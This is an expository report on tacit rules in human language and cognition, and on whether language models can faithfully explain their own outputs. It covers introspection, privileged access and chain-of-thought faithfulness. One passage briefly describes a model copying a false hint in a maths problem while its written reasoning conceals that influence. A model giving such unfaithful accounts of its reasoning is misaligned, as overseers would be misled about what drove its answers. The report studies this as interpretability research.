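# Tacit rules and the limits of asking language models to explain their own behaviour

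## What is a tacit rule, and what would it take for a model to report one?

The plurals *cats* and *dogs* are both spelled with an s, but English speakers pronounce it as s in *cats* and as z in *dogs*. The rule is that the ending is s after consonants made without vibrating the vocal cords, such as t, p and k, and z after sounds made with vibration, such as g, b, n and vowels. (After hissing sounds, speakers add a short vowel before the ending, as in *buses*.) Speakers extend the rule to words they have never met, as young children did in a well-known experiment with invented nouns, so they cannot simply be recalling memorised plurals. Yet few adults can explain why *dogs* ends in a z sound, and many have never noticed that it does.

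A tacit rule is a regularity that guides an agent's behaviour but that the agent cannot state. An explicit rule is one the agent can state, such as the rule that drivers stop at a red light. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who coined the term "tacit knowledge", wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Gilbert Ryle had argued in 1945 that knowing how to do something does not reduce to knowing facts.

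Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also write according to regularities that nobody spelled out for them. Unlike the puzzled English speaker, they nearly always produce an answer when a user asks for their reasons. In this report, a self-explanation means a model's own statement, given on request, of why or how it produced an output. That statement may have nothing to do with the real cause of the output.

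### Fitting a rule and following one

A cyclist rounding a corner moves as certain equations of physics predict, but she keeps her balance without knowing any of them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* uses this example to raise the possibility that the plural rule might likewise only describe what English speakers do, without corresponding to anything in their heads.

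The philosopher W. V. Quine distinguished behaviour that fits a rule from behaviour guided by one. Behaviour fits a rule when it conforms to the rule. In Quine's strict sense, a rule guides behaviour only when the person knows the rule and can state it, so the plural rule guides hardly anyone. The linguist Noam Chomsky held that speakers do carry the grammar inside them and use it, but in a form they cannot consult. Most commentators think Chomsky answered Quine's objections, but King argues in *Quine and Chomsky* that he did not.

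Chomsky needs a position between explicit knowledge of a rule and mere conformity to it, and the philosopher Martin Davies worked one out in 1990. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) applies it to language models. A program has explicit knowledge if, when a user asks, it looks up the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" in a database. Budding's example of mere conformity is a network that sorts pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. Its behaviour may fit the rule "pointy ears mean cat" and the rule "slitted pupils mean cat" equally well. Testing it on a picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils could show which rule fits, but that rule would still only describe the network's output. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule when no part of the system spells the rule out, but some structure inside it corresponds to the rule and causes the behaviour.

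Researchers can test this version of the distinction by altering the structure and observing the effect. Budding's main case is an experiment in which Meng and colleagues found where a model stored the Eiffel Tower's location and edited it from Paris to Berlin. The model then wrote that a visitor walking to the tower passes the Brandenburg Gate. Changing one stored association had changed related sentences, as one would expect if the association had been guiding them. Davies denied that neural networks could meet his conditions, and Budding calls the evidence that current models meet them preliminary.

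Philosophers also dispute whether any of this counts as knowledge, since a person who knows something in the ordinary sense can usually assert it. Speaking of rules avoids that dispute but leaves a gap in Budding's account. Her criterion for a tacit rule is that an engineer cannot simply read it off the system. That leaves open whether the model could put the rule into words, which only experiments can settle.

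### What happens when a model answers

A language model takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. After "The Eiffel Tower is in", most of the probability goes to "Paris". Software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one.

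One such run is a forward pass. The text enters as lists of numbers, which a stack of layers transforms into probabilities for the next token. The numbers in between are the model's activations. How each layer transforms its input depends on the model's weights, which stay fixed while the model is in use. Training sets the weights. The model predicts the next token in an enormous number of real texts, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. Developers can later continue this process on a smaller set of examples, which is called fine-tuning. No one enters a rule for plurals at any point, and a single weight does not usually correspond to a single rule.

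When a user asks the model why it gave a certain answer, the reply comes from new forward passes over a text that includes the earlier question, the answer and the request for reasons. These passes can draw on activations at earlier points in the text, so the original computation can influence the explanation. But the training texts also contain many examples of people giving reasons, and a model can write a plausible reason by continuing that pattern, without drawing on those activations.

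A chain of thought is reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer, so, unlike a self-explanation written afterwards, it can help produce that answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, works out that 25 + 144 = 169, takes the square root to get 13, and adds the three sides to reach 30. Each line becomes input for the next, so the model can use the 13 when it writes the sum, though it may still have reached 30 some other way.

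### Three questions for a model

Researchers ask models for several kinds of self-description. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by what they describe, including a model's behaviour, its internal mechanisms, its uncertainty and the changes that fine-tuning made to its weights. Three questions matter most for the problem of tacit rules.

One thing we can ask a model to report is what it would do. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) asked models questions such as "Given this prompt, would your output be an odd or an even number?" The reply is easy to check by giving the model that prompt and looking at its output.

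Another question is which parts of the input influenced the answer. Barez and colleagues imagine that the triangle problem comes with a false hint, "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", and that the model answers 32. A counterfactual test, which changes one feature of the input to see whether the answer changes, can check whether the hint caused this. In this case, the test is to delete the hint. But the test can miss a cause. If the prompt contained two such hints, deleting either one might not change the answer, even though the hints together caused it.

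We still don't know whether the model added the sides and then discarded the result, or copied the hint without adding anything. Deleting parts of the input and rerunning the model can't settle this for certain, because two models could respond alike to every change of input and still work differently inside. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, describe a more direct method, activation patching. They run a model on "Paris is the capital of" and again on "Rome is the capital of", copy some activations from the second run into the first, and record whether the output changes. If it does, the answer depended on something in the copied activations.

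Someone who can answer one question about their own behaviour may be unable to answer the next. An English speaker can predict with complete confidence how she would pronounce the plural of an invented word. After trying a few examples, she may work out that the ending depends on the word's last sound, but she can't report anything about the process that picks it.

### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the behaviour. It is plausible if it sounds right to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, set out this distinction for language technology and warned against confusing the two. Their example is a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the program's real reasoning. In that situation,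 a convincing but wrong explanation may be the worst outcome.

Human readers cannot measure an explanation's faithfulness by judging how good it looks. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that a reader who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation, and one who doesn't know can only say whether it is convincing. They also show that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with its help, because the type of highlight would tell them whether the answer was correct, yet every highlight would misstate what the model had relied on.

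Barez and colleagues break down faithfulness further for chains of thought. Each step must be causally relevant, so replacing it with its negation should change the answer. The conclusion must depend on the stated reasoning, and that reasoning must be complete, meaning it omits no critical cause. In the triangle case, a chain that sets out the sum and then gives 32 without mentioning the hint fails both of these last two requirements. The final criterion is soundness, meaning that the reasoning meets the proper standards of logic or law. Soundness fits badly with the other criteria because an accurate account of wrong reasoning is still faithful. Barez and colleagues concede this before listing soundness as a necessary condition.

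An explanation need not list every multiplication in the forward pass. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that any explanation simplifies and so must be unfaithful somewhere, and that researchers should ask how faithful it is and for which inputs. Nobody can observe faithfulness directly, so researchers use substitutes such as counterfactual tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that different substitutes may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

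Confabulation is one way an explanation can be plausible but unfaithful. It means making up a sincere-sounding explanation after the fact, without access to the real cause. The term comes from the study of people, where Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the phenomenon famous in 1977. Confabulation differs from lying because a liar knows the true reason and hides it. A confabulated explanation can still be correct, by luck or a good guess.

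### Privileged access

Whether a report is true and how it was produced need separate tests. A student who has read a phonology textbook can correctly state the plural rule that describes her own speech, but she learned it from the book and could say the same about any other English speaker. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) makes the point with an example in which an experimenter takes a sleeper's temperature. On waking, the sleeper reads the thermometer and correctly announces that she has a fever, as anyone else in the room could have done.

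A system has privileged access when it has information about itself that an outside observer with the same inputs and outputs lacks. The standard human example is hunger, which Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) borrow from philosophy in *In-Context Neurofeedback*. A person knows she is hungry without watching her own face, while others have to rely on her expression or what she says.

The basic test is whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than an equally informed outsider does. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned one model on examples of its own behaviour and a second model on the same kind and number of examples of the first model's behaviour. Both then had to predict the first model's behaviour on new tasks. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself better than GPT-4o predicted it, by 17 percentage points. GPT-4o is generally the more capable model, so it should have done better if the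 examples were all that mattered.

To make the comparison with an outsider fair, Song and colleagues require that the model's own method be more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. If the outsider does equally well, the model might still have inside information that it failed to use on that task. So far the results depend on the task. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) ran a version of the test on two smaller models and found that the outsider did just as well. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compared explanations instead, and found that a model's own explanation helped observers predict its behaviour more than an explanation from another model that had given the same answer. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions,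 but is neither universal nor reliable.

Passing the test would still not count as introspection for some people. In the broad sense, a model introspects when its report of an internal state depends on that state. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) also require the model to form a representation that is about its own states. They describe a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Its reports could be accurate and would depend on the internal state, even though nothing in the system monitors that state as such.

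### Asking a model and looking inside it

Apart from watching what a model does, there are two ways to find out what rules it follows. Elicitation means asking the model questions and reading its answers. Interpretability means examining or altering its internal computation, as activation patching does. Binder and colleagues hope that elicitation could one day replace much of the painstaking work of interpretability. Asking takes little effort, works on any model that can hold a conversation, and gives a result that is already in words. But an answer is evidence about the model's computation only if the two are connected, and the answer alone cannot establish that they are.

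Interpretability methods get closer to the causes of a model's behaviour, but they have limits. Barez and colleagues note that the methods that give detailed results often scale poorly to large models, while less demanding ones tend to give coarse descriptions or mere correlations. Altering activations can also have unintended side effects. An interpretability result is therefore a better standard than a model's self-report, but it is still an estimate, and when the two conflict, the interpretability result may be the one that is wrong.

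Researchers can test a language model in ways that linguists cannot test a human speaker. They can run the model twice on the same text with one word changed, record every activation, and overwrite any of them. This lets them directly compare what the model does, what happens inside it and what it reports about itself. They still need to establish which of its reports about its behaviour, its influences or its computation can be faithful, and how they could tell.

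## Why can fluent speakers not state the grammar they use?

Most English speakers, if asked how they form plurals, will say that they add an s. That describes the spelling, but the same people correctly pronounce the ending of *dogs* as "z" and the ending of *buses* as "iz" without thinking about it.

### Plurals of invented words

In *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (1958), the psychologist Jean Berko reported an experiment that used invented nouns to test how children form plurals. She showed each child a picture of a bird-like animal and called it a wug. The next picture had two of them, and the child had to finish the sentence "There are two ...".

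Berko tested 61 first-graders, aged five and a half to seven, and 19 preschoolers aged four and five. Another 14 preschoolers answered half of the questions. Berko scored the children against the answers of twelve college graduates. Of the children, 91 per cent gave the right plural for *wug* and 86 per cent for *lun*. Only 36 per cent gave *tasses* as the plural of *tass*, although 91 per cent could say *glasses*. Nearly all the rest confidently gave the plural as *tass*. Berko concluded that the children had a simpler rule than adults: add s or z, but leave the word unchanged if it already ends in a hissing sound.

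The result for *lun* is better evidence of a rule than the result for *wug*. English does not allow an s sound straight after a g, so a child who simply added a hissing sound to *wug* would end up with a z anyway. English allows either sound after an n, as in *hens* and *hence*, but no child added an s sound to *lun*.

Berko asked the children why some everyday things have the compound names they do. Two thirds of those who answered about Thanksgiving said that the name comes from eating lots of turkey. One child said breakfast gets its name because you have to eat it fast when you rush to school. Another said that a handkerchief is something you hold in your hand while you go "kerchoo", and one of the college graduates gave the same explanation. All of them could use the words correctly. Berko also noted that many adults feel they are adding a d sound to *stop* when they say *stopped*, although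 the sound is a t. She suspected that the spelling might be misleading them. She did not ask the children how they made plurals, though she thought it would be interesting to try.

### Where "wanna" can go

Speakers at least realise that plurals follow a rule. Few suspect that *wanna* does too, and most would describe it as a casual way of saying "want to". Yet *wanna* cannot replace "want to" everywhere. "Who do you wanna visit?" is fine, but "Who do you wanna visit Paris?" strikes most speakers as wrong, even though "Who do you want to visit Paris?" is a normal question.

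Noam Chomsky explained the difference by where *who* belongs in the sentence. As statements, the questions are "You want to visit who" and "You want who to visit Paris". In the second, *who* stands between *want* and *to*. Chomsky proposed that when *who* moves to the front of the question, it leaves a silent gap that keeps *want* and *to* from merging.

*When Intuitions Fail* (Labov 1996) describes an experiment by Karins and Nagy that tested Chomsky's rule without asking anyone about grammar. Listeners heard a story in which a mailman and an old lady struggle over some money she has dropped, while a policewoman and a big strong guy stand nearby. The story ended with "Which one would you want to help?" for some listeners and "Which one would you wanna help?" for others. The question can mean "whom would you help?" or "who should do the helping?", but the rule excludes the second meaning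 when the speaker says *wanna*. Of the 39 people who heard "want to", 82 per cent took the question to be about who should do the helping, compared with 35 per cent of the 77 who heard *wanna*.

So *wanna* changed what people understood in the direction the rule predicts, and probably few of them could have said why. But a third of them still chose the meaning the rule excludes. Labov also lists people breaking the rule in ordinary speech, including President George Bush, who told voters in 1992 that they would have to decide "who you wanna lead this country". Labov thinks the constraint is real but probably variable, which would mean that linguists have also been stating it too simply.

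### Asking for judgments instead of explanations

Because speakers explain their grammar poorly, linguists ask them which sentences sound right instead. In *Linguistic Judgments As Evidence*, the philosopher Steven Gross gives the example that "There are three green books on the table" is acceptable, while "There are green three books on the table" is not. Two sentences that differ in only one respect, like these, form a minimal pair. The speaker only has to say which is better, and the linguist works out the rule from many such answers.

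A linguist studying *wanna* might first guess that English bars it from questions, but "Who do you wanna visit?" sounds fine. The next guess might be that the mention of Paris causes the problem, but "Who do you wanna visit in Paris?" sounds fine too. After enough of these tests, the linguist suspects that in the odd sentences something must have stood between *want* and *to*. The speaker has only called each sentence "fine" or "odd", and the rule is the linguist's hypothesis about what lies behind those answers.

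How good a sentence sounds also depends on more than grammar. "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died" obeys the rules of English, but it sounds terrible because readers lose track of which animal did what. For this reason, Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida (2013) use the term "acceptability judgments" rather than "grammaticality judgments" in *A comparison of informal and formal acceptability judgments using a random sample*. Speakers can report how a sentence sounds, but they have no conscious access to the grammar that partly determines their judgment.

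Most published judgments come from linguists consulting themselves and a few colleagues, and critics have worried for decades that knowing the theory might change how a sentence sounds to them. To check, Sprouse and colleagues drew 150 pairs of sentences at random from ten years of a leading journal, *Linguistic Inquiry*. One pair was a duplicate, leaving 149. They wrote eight versions of each pair, so that no result would depend on a particular choice of words, and recruited 936 people online. A third of the participants rated sentences on a seven-point scale, a third rated them against a reference sentence, and a third chose the better sentence of each pair.

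The public agreed with the linguists on between 85 and 99 per cent of the pairs, depending on the task and the statistics. Sprouse and colleagues favour an estimate of 95 per cent, with a margin of error of a little over five points. That estimate comes from the task of choosing the better sentence, in which 141 of the 149 pairs came out clearly as published and four came out clearly the other way round. Mahowald and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2016 with 100 pairs from the same journal, and FORRT's atlas of replications lists the repeat as successful on its page for *A comparison of informal and formal acceptability judgments using a random sample*. Mahowald and colleagues also found that some published contrasts are very large while others are tiny or absent.

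These are good results for a method that looks so casual, but they cover only simple judgments of how a sentence sounds, which make up about half of the English examples in the journal. Judgments about what a sentence can mean, or whom a pronoun refers to, might do worse. Sprouse and colleagues point out that agreement can't prove a judgment is correct, since the linguists and the public could share a bias.

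### Speakers who deny what they say

Labov compared what people said about their speech with recordings and observations of it. In Philadelphia, white speakers of every class use *anymore* to mean "nowadays", as in "Cars are sure expensive anymore." In 1973 and 1974 Labov and colleagues identified twelve people who used it freely but rejected it when asked. One, a 58-year-old builder called Jack Greenberg, rejected it so convincingly that Labov felt he had to believe him. Two weeks later someone overheard Greenberg asking a plumber, "Do you know what's a lousy show anymore? Johnny Carson." A 42-year-old woman said she had never heard the expression, though she had used it earlier in the same interview.

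People are also bad at reporting how they end a conversation. Labov compared the answers of 33 people with 234 observed goodbyes, in which the most common last word was *bye-bye*. When told this, speakers usually refuse to believe it, because they think of *bye-bye* as childish.

Outsiders sometimes interpret a dialect's grammar more accurately than its own speakers do. In African American Vernacular English, "She BIN married", with heavy stress on "BIN", means that she married long ago and still is. In a study of Black adults in West Philadelphia, 85 per cent understood it this way. In a later survey, mostly of university students, Black students gave that answer much less often. White students with many Black friends or classmates gave it significantly more often than the Black students did. Labov suspects that contact with standard English at university had overlaid the Black students'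 judgments, whereas the white students were reporting what they had heard other people say. The result casts doubt on the assumption that speakers have privileged access to their own dialect.

Failures like these follow some pattern. *When intuitions don't fail* compared the judgments of 530 speakers across Scotland with recordings of the same people in conversation. The two matched for "His van needs washed", which people use all over the country and 80 per cent accepted. "I cannae see nothing" also turned up in recordings from all over Scotland, but only 43 per cent accepted it, and people in some places rejected it even though it appeared in the recordings from there. The study attributes this to stigma, since schools everywhere teach that double negatives are bad English and this one has no local appeal to compensate.

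Stigma does not explain speakers' wrong judgments about *anymore*, because Labov could detect none attached to the word. He still thinks that judgments are reliable for the great majority of sentences that linguists cite, but it bothers him that nobody can yet predict which judgments will be badly wrong.

### What is a judgment?

According to a view usually credited to Chomsky, the inner grammar that produces a speaker's sentences also supplies her judgments about them. The philosopher Michael Devitt calls this the "voice of competence" view and rejects it. He argues that judgments about sentences are ordinary opinions, formed quickly and without reflection, and shaped by what the speaker has come to believe about language. On this account, a Philadelphian who denies saying *anymore* has a mistaken theory of her own dialect.

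This fits Labov's cases better than it fits *wanna*. It is hard to see where an ordinary person would have picked up a theory about which questions allow *wanna*, yet Karins and Nagy's listeners responded to the difference. Devitt can answer that speakers try a sentence out, notice whether it gives them trouble, and form an opinion on that basis, but that opinion would still depend largely on their grammar.

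Gross, in *Linguistic Intuitions*, proposes a mechanism somewhere between these views. People monitor speech for mistakes as they produce and hear it, which must involve some kind of error signal, and Gross suggests that at least some judgments come from these signals. Schütze and Sprouse (2011) likewise compare acceptability to loudness or pain, which people perceive directly and can only report.

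If Devitt is right that judgments draw on theory, linguists should be better judges because they have better theories. Gross and Culbertson, in *Revisited Linguistic Intuitions*, defend their experimental evidence against this prediction, while Devitt maintains that they have misunderstood what linguists claim. Scott-Phillips, in *Why Do Humans Have Linguistic Intuition?*, doubts that people have any sense of grammar at all. Listeners assume that what someone says to them is worth the effort of interpreting. Scott-Phillips argues that a sentence such as "I don't want going to the cinema" sounds odd because its form prevents that assumption from holding, even though anyone can guess what it means.

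Whether grammatical judgments are error signals or opinions makes little difference to what speakers can explain. A speaker would learn from an error signal that something is wrong with "green three books", but not what is wrong. If her judgment is an opinion, it is about a particular sentence, and she may have no opinion, or a bad one, about the rule behind it.

### Learners who can state a rule and still break it

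People who learn a language as adults often have the opposite problem. They can recite that an English verb takes an s after *he*, *she* or *it*, and a minute later say "she go". In 1975 Stephen Krashen and Pauline Pon published a study of one such learner, a Chinese speaker they called P. They collected her mistakes in everyday conversation over several weeks. When they showed her the mistakes, P could correct nearly all of them and usually name the rule she had broken. She also wrote English with very few errors, since writing gave her time to apply what she knew.

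Time seems to be the deciding factor. In 2005, Rod Ellis gave a group of learners several tests and checked which scores were correlated. People who judged sentences well under time pressure also tended to do well at speaking tasks. Skill at explaining rules was correlated with skill at spotting errors without time pressure. Linguists still disagree about whether knowing how to state a rule can ever develop into using it fluently. Krashen argued that it never does, and that learners can use a stated rule only to check their speech, while others think it does with enough practice.

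A correct statement of a rule is therefore poor evidence that the rule guides what someone says. P explained the English verb ending accurately, but her explanation didn't match how she was speaking.

### Is there a rule in the head to report?

This section has so far assumed that fluent speakers have a rule inside them that they fail to describe. W. V. Quine questioned that assumption in 1970. Two different grammars can allow exactly the same sentences, so both will fit everything a speaker says and every judgment she makes. Quine asked what would make one of them her grammar if she can't state either.

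The English plural shows how this can happen. Leaving aside words that end in hissing sounds, which take their own ending, one version of the rule is a list: s comes after p, t, k, f and the th in *myth*, and z comes after everything else. Another version is that s comes after any sound made without vibrating the vocal cords. The two versions give the same plural for every English word, but the linguist Morris Halle described a way to tell them apart, which he credited to Lise Menn. Some English speakers pronounce the name *Bach* with the German ch, a sound made without vibration that is not on the list. They pronounce its plural with an s, but would use a z if they had learned the list.

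But Quine's problem recurs with a different pair of rules. Berko pointed out that children might choose between s and z, or they might always add z, which a general habit of English pronunciation turns into s after sounds like k. Both rules predict the right plural of *Bach*. She leaned towards the second, because English has the pronunciation habit anyway, but no plural a child produced could have proved her right.

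Chomsky answered that every science has to choose between theories that fit the same data, and that linguists can look for evidence beyond speakers' judgments, such as how children learn or what other languages have in common. Gareth Evans gave a more specific reply in 1981, using an imaginary language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine into a hundred sentences. A speaker might store the meaning of each sentence separately, or store the meaning of each name and predicate along with a rule for combining them. Her answers about the hundred sentences would be the same either way. But in the second case, an injury that wipes out one name should make her lose all ten sentences that contain it, and learning a new name should let her immediately understand ten new ones. Martin Davies built his account of tacit knowledge on this idea.

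Whether an inner grammar counts as knowledge is a separate dispute. In *What Every Speaker Knows* (1971), Stephen Stich argued that people know nothing interesting about their language just because they can speak it. Someone who knows a fact can at least understand a statement of it, but many competent speakers cannot understand the rules in a linguist's grammar. Stich compared speakers to projectiles. A theory of trajectories correctly describes a projectile's path, and adding that the projectile knows the theory would explain nothing more.

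Thomas Nagel suggested that speakers know the rules unconsciously. Patients in psychoanalysis can come to recognise an unconscious belief as their own, and Nagel thought speakers feel the same recognition when they see a rule they have followed for years. Stich replied that nobody who has studied a modern grammar has this experience. To test a rule, speakers have to work out what it implies for particular sentences and then judge how those sentences sound. Speakers and linguists are in the same position when looking for the rules, because both have to rely on the speaker's judgments.

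Jerry Fodor defended tacit knowledge differently, arguing that an organism tacitly knows a procedure if the best simulation of its behaviour uses that procedure. Stich objected that a grammar classifies sentences but gives no instructions for recognising them, so it is not a procedure. Any number of procedures would produce the same classification, some without using the grammar's rules at all. He even denied that speakers know a particular sentence is grammatical before they hear it, just as people don't know how a wine tastes before they taste it. He admitted that his conviction on this point was stronger than his arguments.

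In 1978 Stich proposed that speakers instead have mental states that help to produce their beliefs but are cut off from the rest of their reasoning, so they can neither become aware of these states nor draw conclusions from them. A grammar stored in this way could make a speaker believe that "green three books" sounds wrong without being available to her as a reason. Chomsky, who thought the dispute was mostly about terminology, proposed in 1980 to say that speakers "cognize" their grammar. He agreed that they cannot become conscious of it.

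If the inner grammar is cut off in this way, a speaker who explains how she forms plurals can only guess, and her guess will often be about spelling, because that is what school taught her. This explanation could apply beyond native languages, since people who learn a small artificial grammar in a laboratory also make judgments they cannot fully explain.

Any system, human or not, could sort good sentences from bad ones accurately without being able to state the rule. Researchers now test language models on minimal pairs, but a high score doesn't show whether the model could explain its choices. Models train on grammar textbooks as well as ordinary prose, so a model may state the plural rule perfectly without using it. Comparing its stated rule with the plurals it writes for invented words like *wug* would at least show whether the two agree.

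## When do people know why they did something?

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people cannot observe how they reach decisions and opinions, and that the reasons they readily give come from somewhere else. Someone who has just recalled their mother's maiden name usually can't say how they remembered it, beyond "it just came to me". People have much more to say about why they took a job or why they like a friend, but Nisbett and Wilson argued that they may be equally ignorant in both cases.

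### Stockings, detergent and a swinging cord

In one of their experiments, disguised as a consumer survey, passers-by examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was of the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of the 52 participants mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewer asked whether it could have affected them, virtually all of them denied it. The researchers had set out to test whether the smell of garments mattered, and found the position effect by accident. A similar survey with 378 people and four different nightgowns produced the same bias to the right.

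In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon". Learning that pair made them more likely to say Tide when they were later asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the average share of students who gave the expected word rose from 10 to 20 per cent. Students explained that Tide was the best-known brand, that their mother used it or that they liked the box. They almost never mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all could still recall them.

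Nisbett and Wilson also drew on a puzzle the psychologist Norman Maier published in 1931. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving as he walked past, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Many said it had just dawned on them. Even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord. Before giving the real hint, Maier showed some people a useless one, twirling a weight on a cord. All of them said the useless hint had helped and the real one had not.

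People also said they were influenced by things that had no effect on them. In one study, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to the emotional impact readers reported, but 86 per cent of those who had read the description said it had added to the impact.

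### What an onlooker would have guessed

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer questions about why they did or felt something by judging which causes are plausible. Someone who says she enjoyed a party because she liked the guests may simply have asked herself why people enjoy parties. She might have used private information only to check quickly that her worst enemies weren't there. Her answer could well be right, since many of our theories about behaviour are right, but she wouldn't have got it by observing her own mind. Nisbett and Wilson wrote that "we sometimes tell more than we can know", reversing Polanyi's remark that we can know more than we can tell.

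If people explain their own behaviour only by applying common theories, an outsider should be able to explain it just as well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read a job applicant's file. They varied five facts: whether the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee during the interview, had been in a serious car accident, and was someone the reader expected to meet. The readers made four judgments about the applicant and said how much each fact had influenced them. Observers who hadn't seen the file said how such facts would influence their own judgments.

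The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

| Judgment of the applicant | Readers' reports and the real effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Readers were accurate about intelligence, where everyone knows that good grades are supposed to count, but the observers were just as accurate. On the other judgments, the readers' reports bore little relation to the real effects but still resembled the observers' guesses. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report proves awareness only if it is more accurate than the report of an observer who has a general description of the situation. Binder and colleagues later applied much the same standard to language models.

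### Did the experiments support the conclusion?

Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had looked for situations in which people would be wrong, and that they were bad at finding them because their predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Some participants might also have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

The detergent experiment also shows only that the word pairs influenced the group, and we can't use it to identify any particular student who gave a false reason. If memorising the pairs raised the expected answers from 10 to 20 per cent, about half of the students who gave those answers would have given them anyway. For them, "my mother uses Tide" could be the correct explanation. For the others, it could be part of the correct explanation, since "ocean" may only bring Tide to mind for someone who already knows the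 brand well.

Position may not have been the cause in the stocking study either. A commentary published with Newell and Shanks's *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014) suggests that shoppers examined the stockings from left to right and switched to the next pair whenever it was as good as the last. Because the stockings were identical, anyone following that rule would choose the rightmost pair. Position would then predict the choice without causing it, and shoppers would have been correct to deny that it mattered. The interviewers asked about position but not about a rule like this.

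Each correlation in the table compares averages for only five facts, so one or two unusual values could change it a great deal. Critics who reanalysed that study with other statistical methods found clear evidence that readers had some access to what had influenced them. A match between readers and observers also does not show how readers arrived at their answers, because a reader who remembered being impressed by the applicant's grades would report the same thing as an observer who guessed that grades matter.

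So these experiments are good evidence that people can be sincerely wrong about their reasons, and that their mistakes follow common beliefs about what influences people. They are much weaker evidence that when people are right, it is only because those beliefs happened to be correct in that case.

### Learning to follow a rule in the laboratory

Psychologists can't go back and observe how adult native speakers learned their grammar, so they have taught adults small invented rule systems instead. In 1967 Arthur Reber asked students to memorise strings of letters such as TPTXVS. He told them only afterwards that the strings obeyed rules about which letters could start a string and which could follow at each point. The students then sorted new strings by whether they obeyed the rules. They did much better than chance, but could say little about the rules. Reber called this implicit learning.

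Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, studied people learning to control a system. In one task, participants managed a simulated sugar factory and tried to reach a target output by choosing how many workers to employ. With workers counted in hundreds and sugar in thousands of tons, the computer used this formula:

new output = 2 × workers − previous output, plus or minus a small random amount

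Suppose the factory has just made 6,000 tons and the manager employs 800 workers. Without the random part, output rises to 10,000 tons, because 2 × 8 − 6 = 10. If the manager keeps the 800 workers, output then falls back to 6,000 tons. This is baffling for anyone who expects the same workforce to produce the same output.

With practice, people got better at running the factory but not at answering questions about how it worked. Explaining the system to them improved their answers, but it improved their control of the factory only if they also had to talk through their decisions. Berry and Broadbent also found that people who controlled the system better tended to give worse answers.

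In *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, Shanks and St. John (1994) raised two objections to calling such knowledge unconscious. Their information criterion requires researchers to ask about the knowledge people are really using. Instead of learning the formula, a factory manager may remember that 800 workers did well the last time output was at 6,000 tons. A question about the general relationship between workers and output would miss this. Reber's students might likewise have learned which pairs of letters often occur together, which would let them reject many bad strings without knowing any of Reber's rules.

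The sensitivity criterion requires the test of awareness to pick up all the relevant conscious knowledge. Open questions such as "what were the rules?" do this poorly, because people leave out hunches and half-remembered details that still help them sort the strings. Shanks and St. John concluded that nobody had yet satisfactorily demonstrated unconscious learning. *Implicit learning* (2023), a review of the field, discusses two further difficulties: people may have forgotten what they knew by the time they are tested, and the measures may be unreliable.

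These objections count more against the word "unconscious" than against the idea of a tacit rule. If Reber's students relied on pairs of letters, his grammar fits their behaviour but doesn't guide it, so they could not have reported the grammar however well he questioned them. Researchers have to find out what a person has learned before they can conclude that the person failed to report it.

### Defending a choice you did not make

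Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a conjuring trick to catch individual people giving false reasons. They showed each of 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed the participant the chosen photograph and asked them to explain the choice. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly handed over the rejected photograph instead.

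Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13 per cent. Counting everyone who later gave any sign of having noticed, the figure was no more than 26 per cent. People noticed more often when they had unlimited time to choose, but not when the two women in a pair looked less alike. Johansson and colleagues named the effect choice blindness. Hall (2010) also found it for taste and smell. When experimenters secretly switched the samples, people detected no more than half of the swaps even between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

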